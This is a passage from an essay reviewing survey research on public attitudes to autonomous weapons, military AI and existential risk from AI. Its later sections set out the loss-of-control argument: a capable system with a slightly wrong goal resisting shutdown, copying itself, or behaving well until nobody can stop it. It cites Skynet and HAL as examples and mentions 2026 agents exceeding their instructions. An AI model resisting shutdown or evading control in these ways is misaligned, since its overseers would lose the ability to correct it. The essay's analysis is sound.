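She added that 50% of Horowitz's respondents remained strongly opposed even after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. But 48% of the unprompted group opposed the weapons, so if the scenario reduced opposition, the two figures can't describe the same measure in comparable groups.

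Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience directly. Carpenter had already shown that people started out opposed, so Horowitz left out scenarios in which the weapons performed worse and tested how far that opposition went. If even a promise to protect troops had changed no one's mind, that would have been strong evidence of a firm public view. He also argued that most people know little about the subject, so some of their answers may not reflect a settled opinion, and that in a real debate politicians and campaigners would supply the context anyway. A bare question is also biased, because someone who dislikes all weapons will say no to autonomous ones, and the pollster will count this as opposition to autonomy.

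I think the bare question is the better measure of a lay intuition, because it records a quick judgement before anyone has offered a reason to change it. Carpenter is also right that people can accept something they think is wrong. But Horowitz's point about weapons in general makes the 55% and the 61% hard to interpret, since neither poll shows how many people would have opposed an ordinary missile. And if a government can win people over by mentioning the safety of its soldiers, their initial opposition doesn't reliably predict what they will tolerate in a war.

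### Accidents, responsibility and dignity

Rosendorf and colleagues separated people's views of autonomy from a general dislike of weapons by making them choose between two drones, even if they hated all drone strikes. In June 2022, they gave 999 American adults a story about a United Nations-mandated operation against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. The commander has learned of a suspected training camp in a village and must decide which drone to send. A human pilot chooses the target of one drone, while a computer program chooses the target of the other without further human input.

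The researchers wanted to test three common objections to autonomous weapons: that they will hit the wrong people by accident, that nobody will be responsible when they do, and that being killed by a machine is an affront to human dignity. Better technology could remove the first objection, but no amount of engineering would make a machine understand what it means to take a life. If people mainly fear accidents, their opposition may fade as the machines improve.

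To test the effect of accidents, the researchers told some groups how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents. They reported the effects as odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the autonomous drone in two groups. The odds are the number of people who chose it divided by the number who did not.

- With no information about mistakes, 7% chose the autonomous drone.
- When the risk was equal for both drones, the odds were 2.0 times as high as with no information. That works out at roughly 13%.
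- When the autonomous drone had a slightly lower risk, the odds were 10.2 times as high as in the equal-risk group, or about 61%.
- When it had a much lower risk, the odds were 1.2 times as high again, or about 66%. This last increase could easily be due to chance.

So a small advantage in accuracy shifted opinion from a large majority against the autonomous drone to a majority for it. Other evidence also suggested that accidents were a major concern. In the group without risk figures, most people who explained why they preferred the human pilot mentioned mistakes. In a separate survey, 300 Americans guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55% of the time, compared with 37% for the piloted one.

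Fear of accidents explains only part of the preference for human pilots. When the stated risk was the same for both drones, about 87% still wanted the human pilot. Some may not have believed the figures. Psychologists have also found that people forgive human errors more readily than machine errors, so the same risk may have seemed worse coming from a machine. About a third chose the pilot even when this meant a much higher risk of killing civilians, which suggests that they were acting on principle or deeply distrusted the technology.

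The format also makes the initial aversion look stronger than it may be, because even a faint preference decides a choice between otherwise equal options. If 93% of shoppers pick a red apple over an equally priced green one, they may still care little about colour, and many might switch if the green one cost a penny less. In the drone experiment, nearly everyone leaned towards human control, but for about half of them a modest difference in civilian risk outweighed that preference.

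Accountability mattered much less than one would expect from the Ipsos list. In the drone experiment, telling some participants that military officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths did not significantly increase their willingness to use the autonomous drone. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than other respondents to choose that drone. It seems that many people agree accountability is a problem when asked about it but do not base their choice on it.

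The evidence on dignity is mixed. A month after the main experiment, 836 of the participants said how far they agreed that even terrorists deserve dignity and that only humans should be allowed to kill other humans, and judged whether an autonomous execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity. People whose answers showed more concern for dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone. This is to be expected, because believing that only humans should kill humans almost implies rejecting the autonomous drone. The link also depended on the stated risks, and many people seemed willing to accept the autonomous drone despite their concern when it was even modestly safer for civilians.

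In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a human and being killed by a computer program, but 41% thought that killing by a program was less ethical. Some people seem to have a moral objection, though "dignity" is probably the wrong word for it. One participant wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands."

### Other countries and other weapons

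All of these participants were American, and the enemy was a terrorist group, which might make people more willing to approve of any weapon. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, together with Anja Dahlmann, therefore ran another experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods, recording them in advance so that they could not later choose whichever analysis gave the best result. Some participants read that the enemy was a terrorist group, and others that it was an aggressive state. They were also given different information about the risk of hitting the wrong target.

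Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* found that information about risk had a similar effect in all four countries, and that the identity of the enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. The centre's summary doesn't report the size of the effects, so we can't tell whether risk information mattered as much as in the first experiment. Still, the findings make it less likely that the first result was peculiar to Americans or depended on their feelings about terrorists.

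People judge a weapon by its type as well as its results. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) ran a conjoint experiment with 1,046 American adults that randomly varied a strike's weapon type, expected civilian casualties and effectiveness. Casualties mattered most, but when the other features were the same, people had a clear order of preference among weapons: cyber attacks, conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and, last, nuclear weapons. They often supported a strike with a more acceptable weapon over one that was more effective or would kill fewer civilians.

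Autonomous weapons were not on that list, so we don't know where they would have ranked. The drone experiment suggests that they have not become taboo in the way nuclear weapons have, at least for most Americans, since a modest reduction in risk changed many people's choice. The two designs are too different for a firm comparison. Still, chemical and nuclear weapons have a long history of prohibition and of real victims, and autonomous weapons have very little of either.

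### Six military uses of AI

Armies use AI for many things besides choosing whom to kill, and people who oppose killer robots may not mind a program that analyzes satellite photographs. The fullest evidence on this comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a preregistered online survey of 9,000 people. Ipsos ran the survey between January and March 2026, with 1,000 respondents in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

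Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three of the uses involve lethal force and three do not, and within each set the AI has more or less freedom to act on its own. These are the average ratings in four of the countries:

| Use of AI | Lethal | UK | Germany | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses satellite images to find supply routes | No | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.50 |
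| Recommends safe evacuation routes | No | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.15 | 5.47 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | No | 4.71 | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5.52 |
| Identifies possible targets for air strikes | Yes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 4.85 | 5.41 |
| Suggests attack options during combat | Yes | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.83 | 5.40 |
| Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | Yes | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 4.98 |

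In all nine countries, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones. Ratings dropped most at the last step, fully autonomous lethal force, where the machine both kills and acts alone, and this use was rated lowest. People who accepted the non-lethal uses also tended to accept the lethal ones, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two sets of ratings.

The level of support is harder to judge. Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint of the scale as 3.5, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. All of the 54 country averages are above 4 except the British rating of fully autonomous lethal force. An average of 4.15, as in Germany, is very close to neutral, and opinions vary widely around it, so it does not show majority approval.

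The averages may also overstate acceptance of military AI, because many people answered "cannot assess" instead of giving a rating. The share who did so ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. Respondents who rated none of the six uses tended to be more opposed to lethal autonomy in principle and to see fewer benefits in AI. If they had been pushed to answer, the averages would probably have been somewhat lower, particularly in France. Similarly, Carpenter found in 2013 that many of her "not sure" respondents leaned against the weapons.

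### What goes with support

Jungherr and colleagues then asked which attitudes best predict a person's average rating of the six uses. They measured each attitude on a scale from 1 to 7 and estimated an equation of this form:

support = 0.45 × benefits + 0.17 × hawkishness + 0.10 × risks + 0.10 × order − 0.02 × trust − 0.01 × principle + other terms

"Benefits" and "risks" are how beneficial and risky a person thinks AI is for society. "Hawkishness" is willingness to use military force. "Order" is confidence in international rules and institutions, and "trust" is trust in China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly. "Principle" is moral opposition to letting machines make life-and-death decisions. The other terms cover age, gender, education and a separate baseline for each country.

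Each number is a coefficient, written b, that shows how much predicted support changes when one attitude rises by a point and everything else stays the same. If two people differ only in that one sees AI as two points more beneficial, the equation predicts that this person will rate military AI 0.9 points higher. A two-point difference in hawkishness predicts a difference of only about a third of a point. People apparently judge military AI largely by their opinion of AI in general, which may come from chatbots and office software. But the survey measured attitudes only once, so it can't show that one causes the other.

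Principled opposition had almost no connection with support for the six uses taken together (β = −0.02). The standardised coefficient β shows the change in the rating when an attitude rises by one standard deviation. The weak connection makes sense, since someone can object to machines that kill on their own and still accept machines that plan evacuations. Principled opposition had a stronger negative connection with support for the fully autonomous lethal system alone (β = −0.17), where the principle most obviously applies, in an analysis that the researchers had not preregistered.

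Even there, the effect is oddly small. In the unstandardised version of that analysis, each extra point of principled opposition lowers the rating by 0.13, so going from one end of the scale to the other lowers it by about 0.8 points (6 × 0.13). One of the statements in the scale is that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable, and one would expect people who fully agree with this to rate such a weapon far lower than people who fully disagree.

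The averages show the same tension. Germans gave an average of 6.17 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never decide over life and death without human control, but 4.15 to a machine that does that. In Spain the figures were 6.09 and 4.87. Part of the reason may be that the survey described the machine as a "defence system" that destroys enemy units on a battlefield, which sounds more acceptable than a robot hunting people through a town. Jungherr and colleagues expect that people would have applied the principle more strongly to an offensive weapon. The contrast resembles the disagreement between Carpenter and Horowitz, except that here the same people answered both the bare question and something closer to a scenario.

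### Why people who see more risk in AI accept more of it

People who saw AI as riskier were more willing to let armies use it, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support. The risk questions covered the usual worries about AI: job losses, losing control over our lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence. Higher perceived risk also went with more support for the fully autonomous lethal system (β = 0.19).

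Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may see military AI as a strategic necessity. If AI is dangerous and rival countries are building it, a country without it is vulnerable. This is plausible, since people reason this way about other weapons, but it doesn't fit the rest of the results very well. People who think the world is lawless should feel the need for military AI most strongly, yet people with more confidence in international rules were more supportive. The link should also be strongest in places with a threatening neighbour, such as Finland and Taiwan, but it was fairly consistent across countries. The best evidence for the explanation is that people who distrust Russia were slightly more supportive in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, though a one-point difference in trust went with a difference of only about 0.05 points in support.

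The researchers also suggest that a high risk rating may partly mean that a person thinks AI is important. Someone who expects AI to change the world may expect both great benefits and great dangers, and may think an army would be foolish to ignore it. This explanation fits the consistency across countries, but it is hard to test because the survey didn't separately measure how important people think AI is or how closely they follow it. The researchers say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

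Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content, could also explain why perceived risk goes with support for military AI. They do not discuss this possibility; I infer it from their published tables. All the questions about risk, benefits, international order and principled opposition were statements that people could agree with, so someone with this habit will score high on all of them. If the habit carries over to rating the six military uses, that person will also appear to support military AI, and perceived risk will seem to go with support even if the two are unrelated.

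The survey shows signs that respondents had a general habit of giving high numbers. Only one of the statements used to predict support, that the use of military force is never justified, ran in the opposite direction from the rest of its scale. It nearly contradicts another statement, that the respondent's country should do everything in its power, including using military force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states. A person who gives one of them a 6 should therefore give the other about a 2, and the two averages should add up to about 8. In Taiwan they were 5.48 and 5.31, which add up to 10.79, and the total was above 8 in all nine countries. The habit would also explain why confidence in the international order had a positive coefficient of 0.10 when the researchers had predicted a negative one.

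Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, is unlikely to explain everything. Respondents rated the six military uses by appropriateness rather than agreement, which should weaken its effect. Ipsos removed 1,388 respondents for answering too quickly or giving the same answer down a whole list. The equation also adjusts for the other agree-or-disagree questions, which should absorb some of it. Some people may also sincerely believe that force is justified only in defence, which would raise both averages.

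If acquiescence played a part, it would also have pushed the coefficient for principled opposition upwards, hiding some of the real resistance to autonomous weapons. That could help explain why people who call such weapons immoral rated them only slightly lower than people who don't. Researchers could check for acquiescence by reversing half of the statements, for example by asking whether people agree that AI will leave most jobs unchanged.

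Even at face value, the link between worry about AI and support for its military uses is weak. A person who is three points more worried would rate those uses only 0.3 points higher. But if a general fear of AI turned people against its use in war, we would expect a strong negative relationship, and there is no sign of one in the survey.

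## How the sense of danger carries over to AI

Most AI systems carry no weapons, so people who fear armed machines need another reason to fear AI in general. Stories may provide one, since films have long shown computers turning on their makers. Hearing AI compared to nuclear weapons or a pandemic may provide another. People may also infer danger from AI's capabilities, since something far smarter than us could presumably outsmart us. General views of AI may in turn influence views of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who see AI as beneficial in general are much more willing to let armies use it.

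### Films about killer robots

Most Americans have seen rogue machines in films. In a 2016 CBS News survey cited in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. *Adopting AI* (2023) suggests such films as one possible reason for low support for autonomous weapons but does not test the idea.

Charli Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young tested this in an experiment they summarised for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a set of hit films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films were fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made a difference. Neither the reminder nor the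 label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had also found no effect from the label in an earlier survey, and she concluded that campaigners were drawing on a fear people already had.

The heaviest science fiction viewers, however, opposed autonomous weapons more than other people did, and their opposition was stronger still when the film questions came first. The link between viewing and opposition is only a correlation, and people who already worry about machines may seek out films about them. The effect of question order is better evidence, but it comes from a small group. If a tenth of the sample counted as heavy viewers, each half of the sample would contain about 50 of them, with a margin of error of about 14 points.

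In Carpenter and Young's experiment, reminding people of these films had no measurable effect. They concluded that the films themselves have no measurable effect on most people, but the experiment can't show what decades of such films have done. That would take a comparison group who had never come across the idea. Their other evidence is better on this point, since only a few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their opposition in their own words.

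Pictures alone also seem to have little effect. In March 2020, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI. Some also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it "could spell the end of humanity", some read both and some read neither. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to see virtual assistants, personal robots, film villains or no picture. The villains were Ultron, from the *Avengers* films, and a Terminator robot with the logo of Skynet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI.

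The pictures had no significant effect overall, but the texts had a small one. Average support was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful text and 2.41 among those who read the alarming text, though neither group differed significantly from people who read no extra text. Text and pictures also had a small combined effect. Support was lowest, at 2.22, when the alarming text came with the film villains, and highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful text came with Siri and Alexa. Those are the extremes of 16 combinations with about 120 people in each, so the true gap is probably smaller. Pictures of menacing robots seem to be able to strengthen the effect of a warning somewhat, but to have little effect without one.

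A film can even make people warmer towards robots. In an experiment by Appel and his co-authors, participants who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer understanding of such robots than those who watched a different film. This clearer understanding was indirectly associated with being more receptive to them. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues surveyed a national panel of Americans for *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* and found that science fiction viewing predicted changes in support for AI only under certain conditions.

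Interviews may explain why the effects are so weak. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, half before the release of ChatGPT and half after. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and asked separately what the student expected to happen. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting. One student's whole description of the bad future was "Like the Matrix!" Another said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

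Most of the students did not expect anything like these films to happen. They thought the films contained some truth but exaggerated it, and they typically put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. The idea of availability would predict otherwise, since the films had given them a detailed picture of disaster and a future that comes easily to mind should seem likely. Perhaps people discount an example when they know a screenwriter made it up. Sixty students in one city are a small and unusual group, but if other people think the same way, reminding them of Skynet would add little, because they already know the story and have decided how seriously to take it.

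### The bomb and the virus

In May 2023, hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A comparison like this could transfer people's dread of those threats directly to AI, much as Johnson and Tversky thought dread of nuclear war might have spread to nuclear reactors.

Comparing AI with nuclear weapons draws attention to some real features of AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that both could cause a catastrophe, both have peaceful and violent uses, and both have led great powers to compete. Both also depend on scarce physical inputs that governments can control, namely enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb and advanced chips for a large AI model.

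But Klyman and Piliero think the differences matter more. A nuclear power plant can run without producing bomb-grade material, so there is a fairly clear line between peaceful and military programmes. AI has no such line, because the system that helps a chemist find a new drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Copying a file is also harder to notice than moving reactors and centrifuges across a border. Private firms built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, and governments built two. Nuclear controls came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but AI had caused no comparable disaster when Klyman and Piliero wrote.

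For lay intuitions, the most important thing the comparison with a bomb leaves out is probably the risk of losing control of AI. A bomb does nothing until somebody decides to use it, so a person who thinks of AI as a kind of bomb will worry about who has it. That worry is sensible when it concerns terrorists and hostile states, but it can lead to the conclusion that AI is safe in the right hands. Many AI safety researchers also fear that even the people who build the most powerful systems will be unable to control them.

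A pandemic is a closer match to AI in this respect. A virus copies itself, spreads without anyone's permission and kills without malice. But it doesn't make plans, and it can't learn about a vaccine in advance and prepare for it.

Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* also argues against the comparison with nuclear war, but on the grounds that it suggests a single sudden blow. It proposes nuclear winter instead, because AI disrupts society through uncertain chains of effects such as disinformation and political polarisation. Nuclear winter may be a more accurate comparison for present-day harms, but it probably conveys danger less well, since most people can picture a mushroom cloud more clearly than a failed harvest two years later.

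A comparison can still be useful when it fits badly. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they often use it in ways that don't require the two technologies to be very similar. One example is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international organisation. It failed, partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Anyone designing an international body for AI can learn from that failure, and can also point out that governments once took such a radical idea seriously. This helps scholars and diplomats, but a voter who hears AI compared to nuclear weapons is unlikely to think of the Baruch Plan.

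Some years before ChatGPT, Americans considered AI a much less serious risk than nuclear weapons. A survey by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, asked them to rate the impact of 15 global risks. The average rating was 3.04 for weapons of mass destruction, 2.69 for the spread of infectious diseases and 2.29 for harmful consequences of AI, the second lowest of the 15. Opinion may have changed a good deal since then, but at the time, most people who heard AI compared to nuclear weapons would have been hearing something they didn't already believe.

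We don't know whether it would have persuaded them, because no published experiment seems to have told one random group that AI is like nuclear weapons, another that it is like a pandemic, and a third neither. The closest work is *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) by the FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues. Its researchers tried out metaphors for AI in interviews, including an amplifier, a telescope and a rigged game, and tested messages in surveys of 7,867 American adults. But the metaphors were all about how AI reproduces society's biases, not catastrophe.

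### Something smarter than us

People can also come to fear AI by thinking about what it might become able to do. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. People may build AI systems that are far more capable than humans at planning, persuasion, research and most other tasks.
2. Such a system may act against the wishes of the people who built it.
3. If it does, people may be unable to stop it, because it can anticipate what they will try.
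4. Building such a system is therefore dangerous.

Fear of weapons helps with part of the argument, because the idea of losing control of a machine doesn't seem strange to anyone who has heard of weapons like the Harpy. But it doesn't supply premise 2, which requires a machine that works very well and does what nobody wanted. A missile that destroys its target does what its makers wanted, and one that hits a school by mistake fails at their aim without pursuing an aim of its own. Mistakes of this kind were a major worry in the drone experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues.

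The argument fails without premise 2, because capability alone is not threatening. Chess programs beat every human player, but people do not fear them. The usual defence of the premise is that developers may give a system a goal slightly different from what they want. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and has plenty of money and computing power. Very different goals therefore lead to the same intermediate steps, which researchers call instrumental convergence. So a capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it had no feelings about them. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) notes that serious writers on the subject put more weight on indifferent AI than on hostile AI.

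There is little evidence on how many people reason this way without help. Some of Vicsek and Pinter's students started from capability, wondering what might come next if ChatGPT could already communicate so fluently. People who hear the case at length can find it convincing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard and found that the median estimate of the risk, if development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The shift was smaller among people who already knew the subject well. An audience that starts at 50% is hardly typical of the public, and the survey can't show whether the argument or the event itself changed their estimates.

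### Bodies, malice and the off switch

Fear of killer robots may not extend to chatbots, partly because people often picture AI with a body. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a survey in which about half of respondents could give a plausible definition of AI and 25% associated it mainly with robots. Films encourage this association. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) cites a study of highly rated science fiction films in which 74 of the 108 AI robots had a humanoid shape. People who think the danger comes from a robot's body may see nothing to fear in a program on a server, even though a program can move money, write malicious code and persuade people to act for it.

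When FrameWorks Institute asked 250 people to define AI, one of the four common ideas was that AI is a sentient, autonomous entity. People then read several definitions, and the two most effective ones made them focus less on sentience. One of these said that AI finds patterns in data but has no awareness. The researchers counted this shift as an improvement in understanding, and it probably was. But it could also reassure people for a bad reason, if they expect harm only from a malicious machine and assume that malice requires consciousness. The argument from capability doesn't depend on consciousness, since even a chess program blocks its opponent's plans without any awareness.

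Many people probably also expect AI to have an off switch. An off switch is a good safety measure for a lawnmower, but a worse one for a system that could copy itself to other computers or behave well until nobody could stop it. Nobody seems to have measured how common this expectation is, or whether the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents acted beyond their instructions, have weakened it.

Everyday use may also make AI seem like an ordinary tool. By the second round of Vicsek and Pinter's interviews, in 2024 and 2025, many students had used ChatGPT or a similar tool. They relied less on science fiction and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. In both rounds, the good futures students imagined were mostly about convenience, such as robots that cook and clean. The move away from science fiction fits psychometric research, which suggests that a technology seems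 less unknown after people have lived with it for years. But some students thought rapid progress had made science fiction films look more realistic.

Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, attribute much of the existential fear to films and a lack of education about AI, and they want better education to reduce it. Two of the three work for Holistic AI, an AI governance company. The film experiments only weakly support their diagnosis, and education might not reduce the fear. A person who stops believing in a robot uprising may feel relieved, or may learn about instrumental convergence and worry for a better reason.

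### Whether plain intuition is enough

People who work on AI risk disagree about how far they can rely on the public's intuitions. In a 2022 essay, the researcher Katja Grace argued that they should think seriously about slowing AI down. She found it odd that some of them had spent years on a plan to build a perfectly benevolent superintelligence, yet thought it delusional to try to get people to stop building a dangerous one.

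In the comments on the essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote that ordinary people easily understand the case for existential risk from AI. He had been discussing it since about 2017 with Uber drivers, academics and people he met at social events. He said the argument is just that things smarter than us can outsmart us and cause us trouble.

Critch's version is easy to follow partly because it leaves premise 2 unstated. A system that can cause trouble won't necessarily do so. Listeners may supply the missing premise from films or from their experience of clever people, who often do pursue their own interests, so it is hard to know what an Uber driver who nods along has agreed to. Drivers are also probably at least as likely as survey respondents to agree regardless of what they think, especially when the passenger will rate them.

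Another commenter accepted that the core argument is simple and said it accounted for much of their own concern. But they thought answering the common objections often takes stranger and less intuitive arguments. People object that nothing like this will happen in their lifetimes, that intelligence far above ours is impossible, that software can't affect the physical world, or that making AI safe will be easy. The commenter added that ease of persuasion proves little, since it is also remarkably easy to convince people that aliens visit Earth or that lottery tickets are worth buying.

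I think this reply is right that agreement is poor evidence of truth, but Critch's argument doesn't depend on that evidence. He was arguing that people outside the field could be useful allies, which only requires them to understand the danger well enough to support sensible measures. The objections are a bigger problem for him, because someone who accepts the simple argument may drop it when a colleague says the danger is a century away. The Budapest students already thought something like that about the disasters in films.

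The commenters also disagreed about what people do once they are convinced. One said nobody disputed that outsiders could recognise the risk, but many who do go on to build more capable AI. The commenter who had listed the objections gave a similar example, saying that OpenAI's founders had hoped to make very powerful AI open to everyone, partly as a defence against misuse, and had not thought through what would happen next. These examples are about engineers and investors, who can do a lot of damage with a half-understood argument, whereas a voter whose whole view is "don't build that" is in no position to start an AI company. Another participant doubted that insiders had much better judgement, since their own movement had trusted several people who turned out to have questionable character.

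### The case for and against the Terminator

Advocates similarly disagree about whether to compare the risk to *The Terminator*. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast that AI risk doesn't look much like the film, and that stories about robots that loathe humanity had damaged work on the problem by making it sound ridiculous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the danger, has complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article.

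skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes both of them and disagrees. On this view the film rests on the same two ideas as the serious argument, that people may create AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Nor does Skynet hate anyone. The operators panic and try to pull the plug, and it fights back because it sees people as a threat. That is close to instrumental convergence. The same is true of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which turns on the crew when they discuss shutting it down, because that would endanger the mission.

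skluug concedes that the time travel is silly and that the film leaves out superintelligence, since humans and machines fight on fairly even terms. But an AI that easily outclassed us would be worse than the Terminator, so this is an odd reason to tell people not to worry about the film. The essay also makes a point about honesty. An advocate who says that the risk is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then describes machines exterminating humanity, will leave listeners confused or suspicious. Other advocates go further and say that most people already have roughly the right idea from Skynet and *The Matrix*, which is that nobody should build such a thing, and that only condescension stops experts from making use of it.

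skluug seems to be right about the plot. Whether audiences remember it that way is another matter, and *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* describes the popular image of AI as one of malevolent machines in an uprising. Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble science fiction.

The experiment by Bingaman and colleagues comes closest to testing the worry that film villains make a warning about AI look silly. People who saw pictures of the villains next to the alarming text were the least favourable to AI of all 16 groups. If the pictures had made the warning look silly, these people should have been more favourable than those who read the text without a picture. The difference between these two groups may be due to chance, and the researchers measured support for AI rather than whether people found the warning credible. Still, the result gives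 no sign that comparing AI to film villains backfires.

It is harder to show that films help. skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who credits *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* with helping to build political support for tracking asteroids. But people had also seen news coverage of a comet hitting Jupiter, so they had a real example as well as the films. An advocate who mentions *The Terminator* could at least explain why Skynet attacks, since its motive, unlike a picture of a robot with a gun, illustrates premise 2.

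## What people fear from AI and what warnings change

The students in Budapest knew the films about machine uprisings, but most didn't expect one. To find out what people do fear from AI, researchers have adapted the psychometric paradigm, the method used to create the map of dread and unknown risk. Philipp Brauner, a communication researcher at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, led one of the most detailed of these studies, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*.

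### Seventy-one things AI might do

AI has too many uses to treat as one item on a list, as psychologists treated nuclear power in the 1970s, so Brauner's team wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. Some were hopeful ("improves our health"), some grim ("considers humans as a threat") and some odd ("is humorous"). The team recruited 1,354 adults from an online panel who resembled the German population in age, gender, education and region, then dropped 254 who had not finished, had rushed or had failed an attention check. Each of the remaining 1,100 people rated 15 randomly chosen statements, which gave every statement about 230 ratings.

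People rated each statement on a six-point scale for how likely it was to come true, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative they found it overall. The researchers converted the answers to a range from −100 to +100. The scale had no neutral option, so the mildest answers on either side count as −20 and +20. The paper prints the averages with percent signs, but they are not probabilities; a likelihood score of −20 means the average answer was a mild "will not happen".

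Across all statements, the average was +13 for likelihood, +35 for risk, −5 for usefulness and −20 for overall value. Only 16 of the 71 statements had a positive average value. Because the list contains many gloomy statements, these figures can't show that Germans dislike AI as a whole, and the differences between statements are more informative.

People saw the most risk in criminals misusing AI (+68), followed by AI supervising our private lives (+67), determining warfare (+66) and administering justice (+65). In most of these, AI has power over people or gives it to someone else. Losing control of AI scored +57, the destruction of many jobs +49 and the destruction of humanity +42. People seem to have expected the job losses to fall mainly on others. Their average likelihood score was +46 for AI destroying many jobs but −18 for AI threatening their own professional future, though more than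 a fifth of the sample had retired.

Strangely, the destruction of humanity scored lower for personal risk (+42) than AI deciding on hiring and firing (+58). Its usefulness score was −29, when one would expect something close to −100. Careless answers can't fully explain this, because about 70% of respondents would have had to click at random to raise the average that far. More probably, many people who found the statement far-fetched chose answers near the middle for everything. If so, the +42 is poor evidence of how bad respondents think extinction would be.

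People can also rate a risk as high without fearing it. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) treats fear as a reaction that arises when a threat seems large and people feel poorly able to cope with it. Someone who expects criminals to misuse AI but trusts their bank to refund them may give a high risk rating without being afraid.

### How people weigh benefits against risks

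Brauner's team then tested how well perceived benefit and perceived risk predict the overall value that people give a statement. Using the average ratings of the 71 statements, they estimated this equation:

value = 0.71 × benefit − 0.50 × risk + 1.5

The constant of 1.5 follows from the published averages. For the statement that humans can no longer control AI, the benefit score was −24 and the risk score was +57, so the equation predicts a value of about −44, and the actual value was −46. Together, the two ratings account for 96% of the variation in value among the statements.

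Benefit has a larger coefficient than risk, even after adjusting for the different spread of the two ratings (the published correlations then imply about 0.67 for benefit and −0.45 for risk). A given improvement in usefulness would therefore raise people's opinion of an application more than an equal reduction in risk. This doesn't mean that people see more benefit than risk in AI. At the overall average ratings, the equation implies that perceived uselessness lowers the value of a typical statement by about 4 points, while perceived risk lowers it by about 17.

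Even that conclusion needs some caution, since benefit may predict value so well partly because people treated them as nearly the same question. Asking whether something is useful is close to asking whether it is positive, and the average answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.90.

Expected likelihood was almost uncorrelated with value (0.05). The survey told people to assume that the development had come true before they judged its value, so anyone who followed that instruction should have ignored likelihood. The result resembles probability neglect, which means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how likely it is, but it can't show that people do this when they form their own opinions about AI.

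### Where experts see less danger

For Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, the obvious next step was to put the same 71 statements to 119 academic AI researchers. These are some of the average scores:

| Within ten years, AI... | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts | Risk, public | Risk, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
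| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | +42 | +31 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | −24 | +57 | +44 |
| is more intelligent than humans | +18 | −6 | +49 | +16 |
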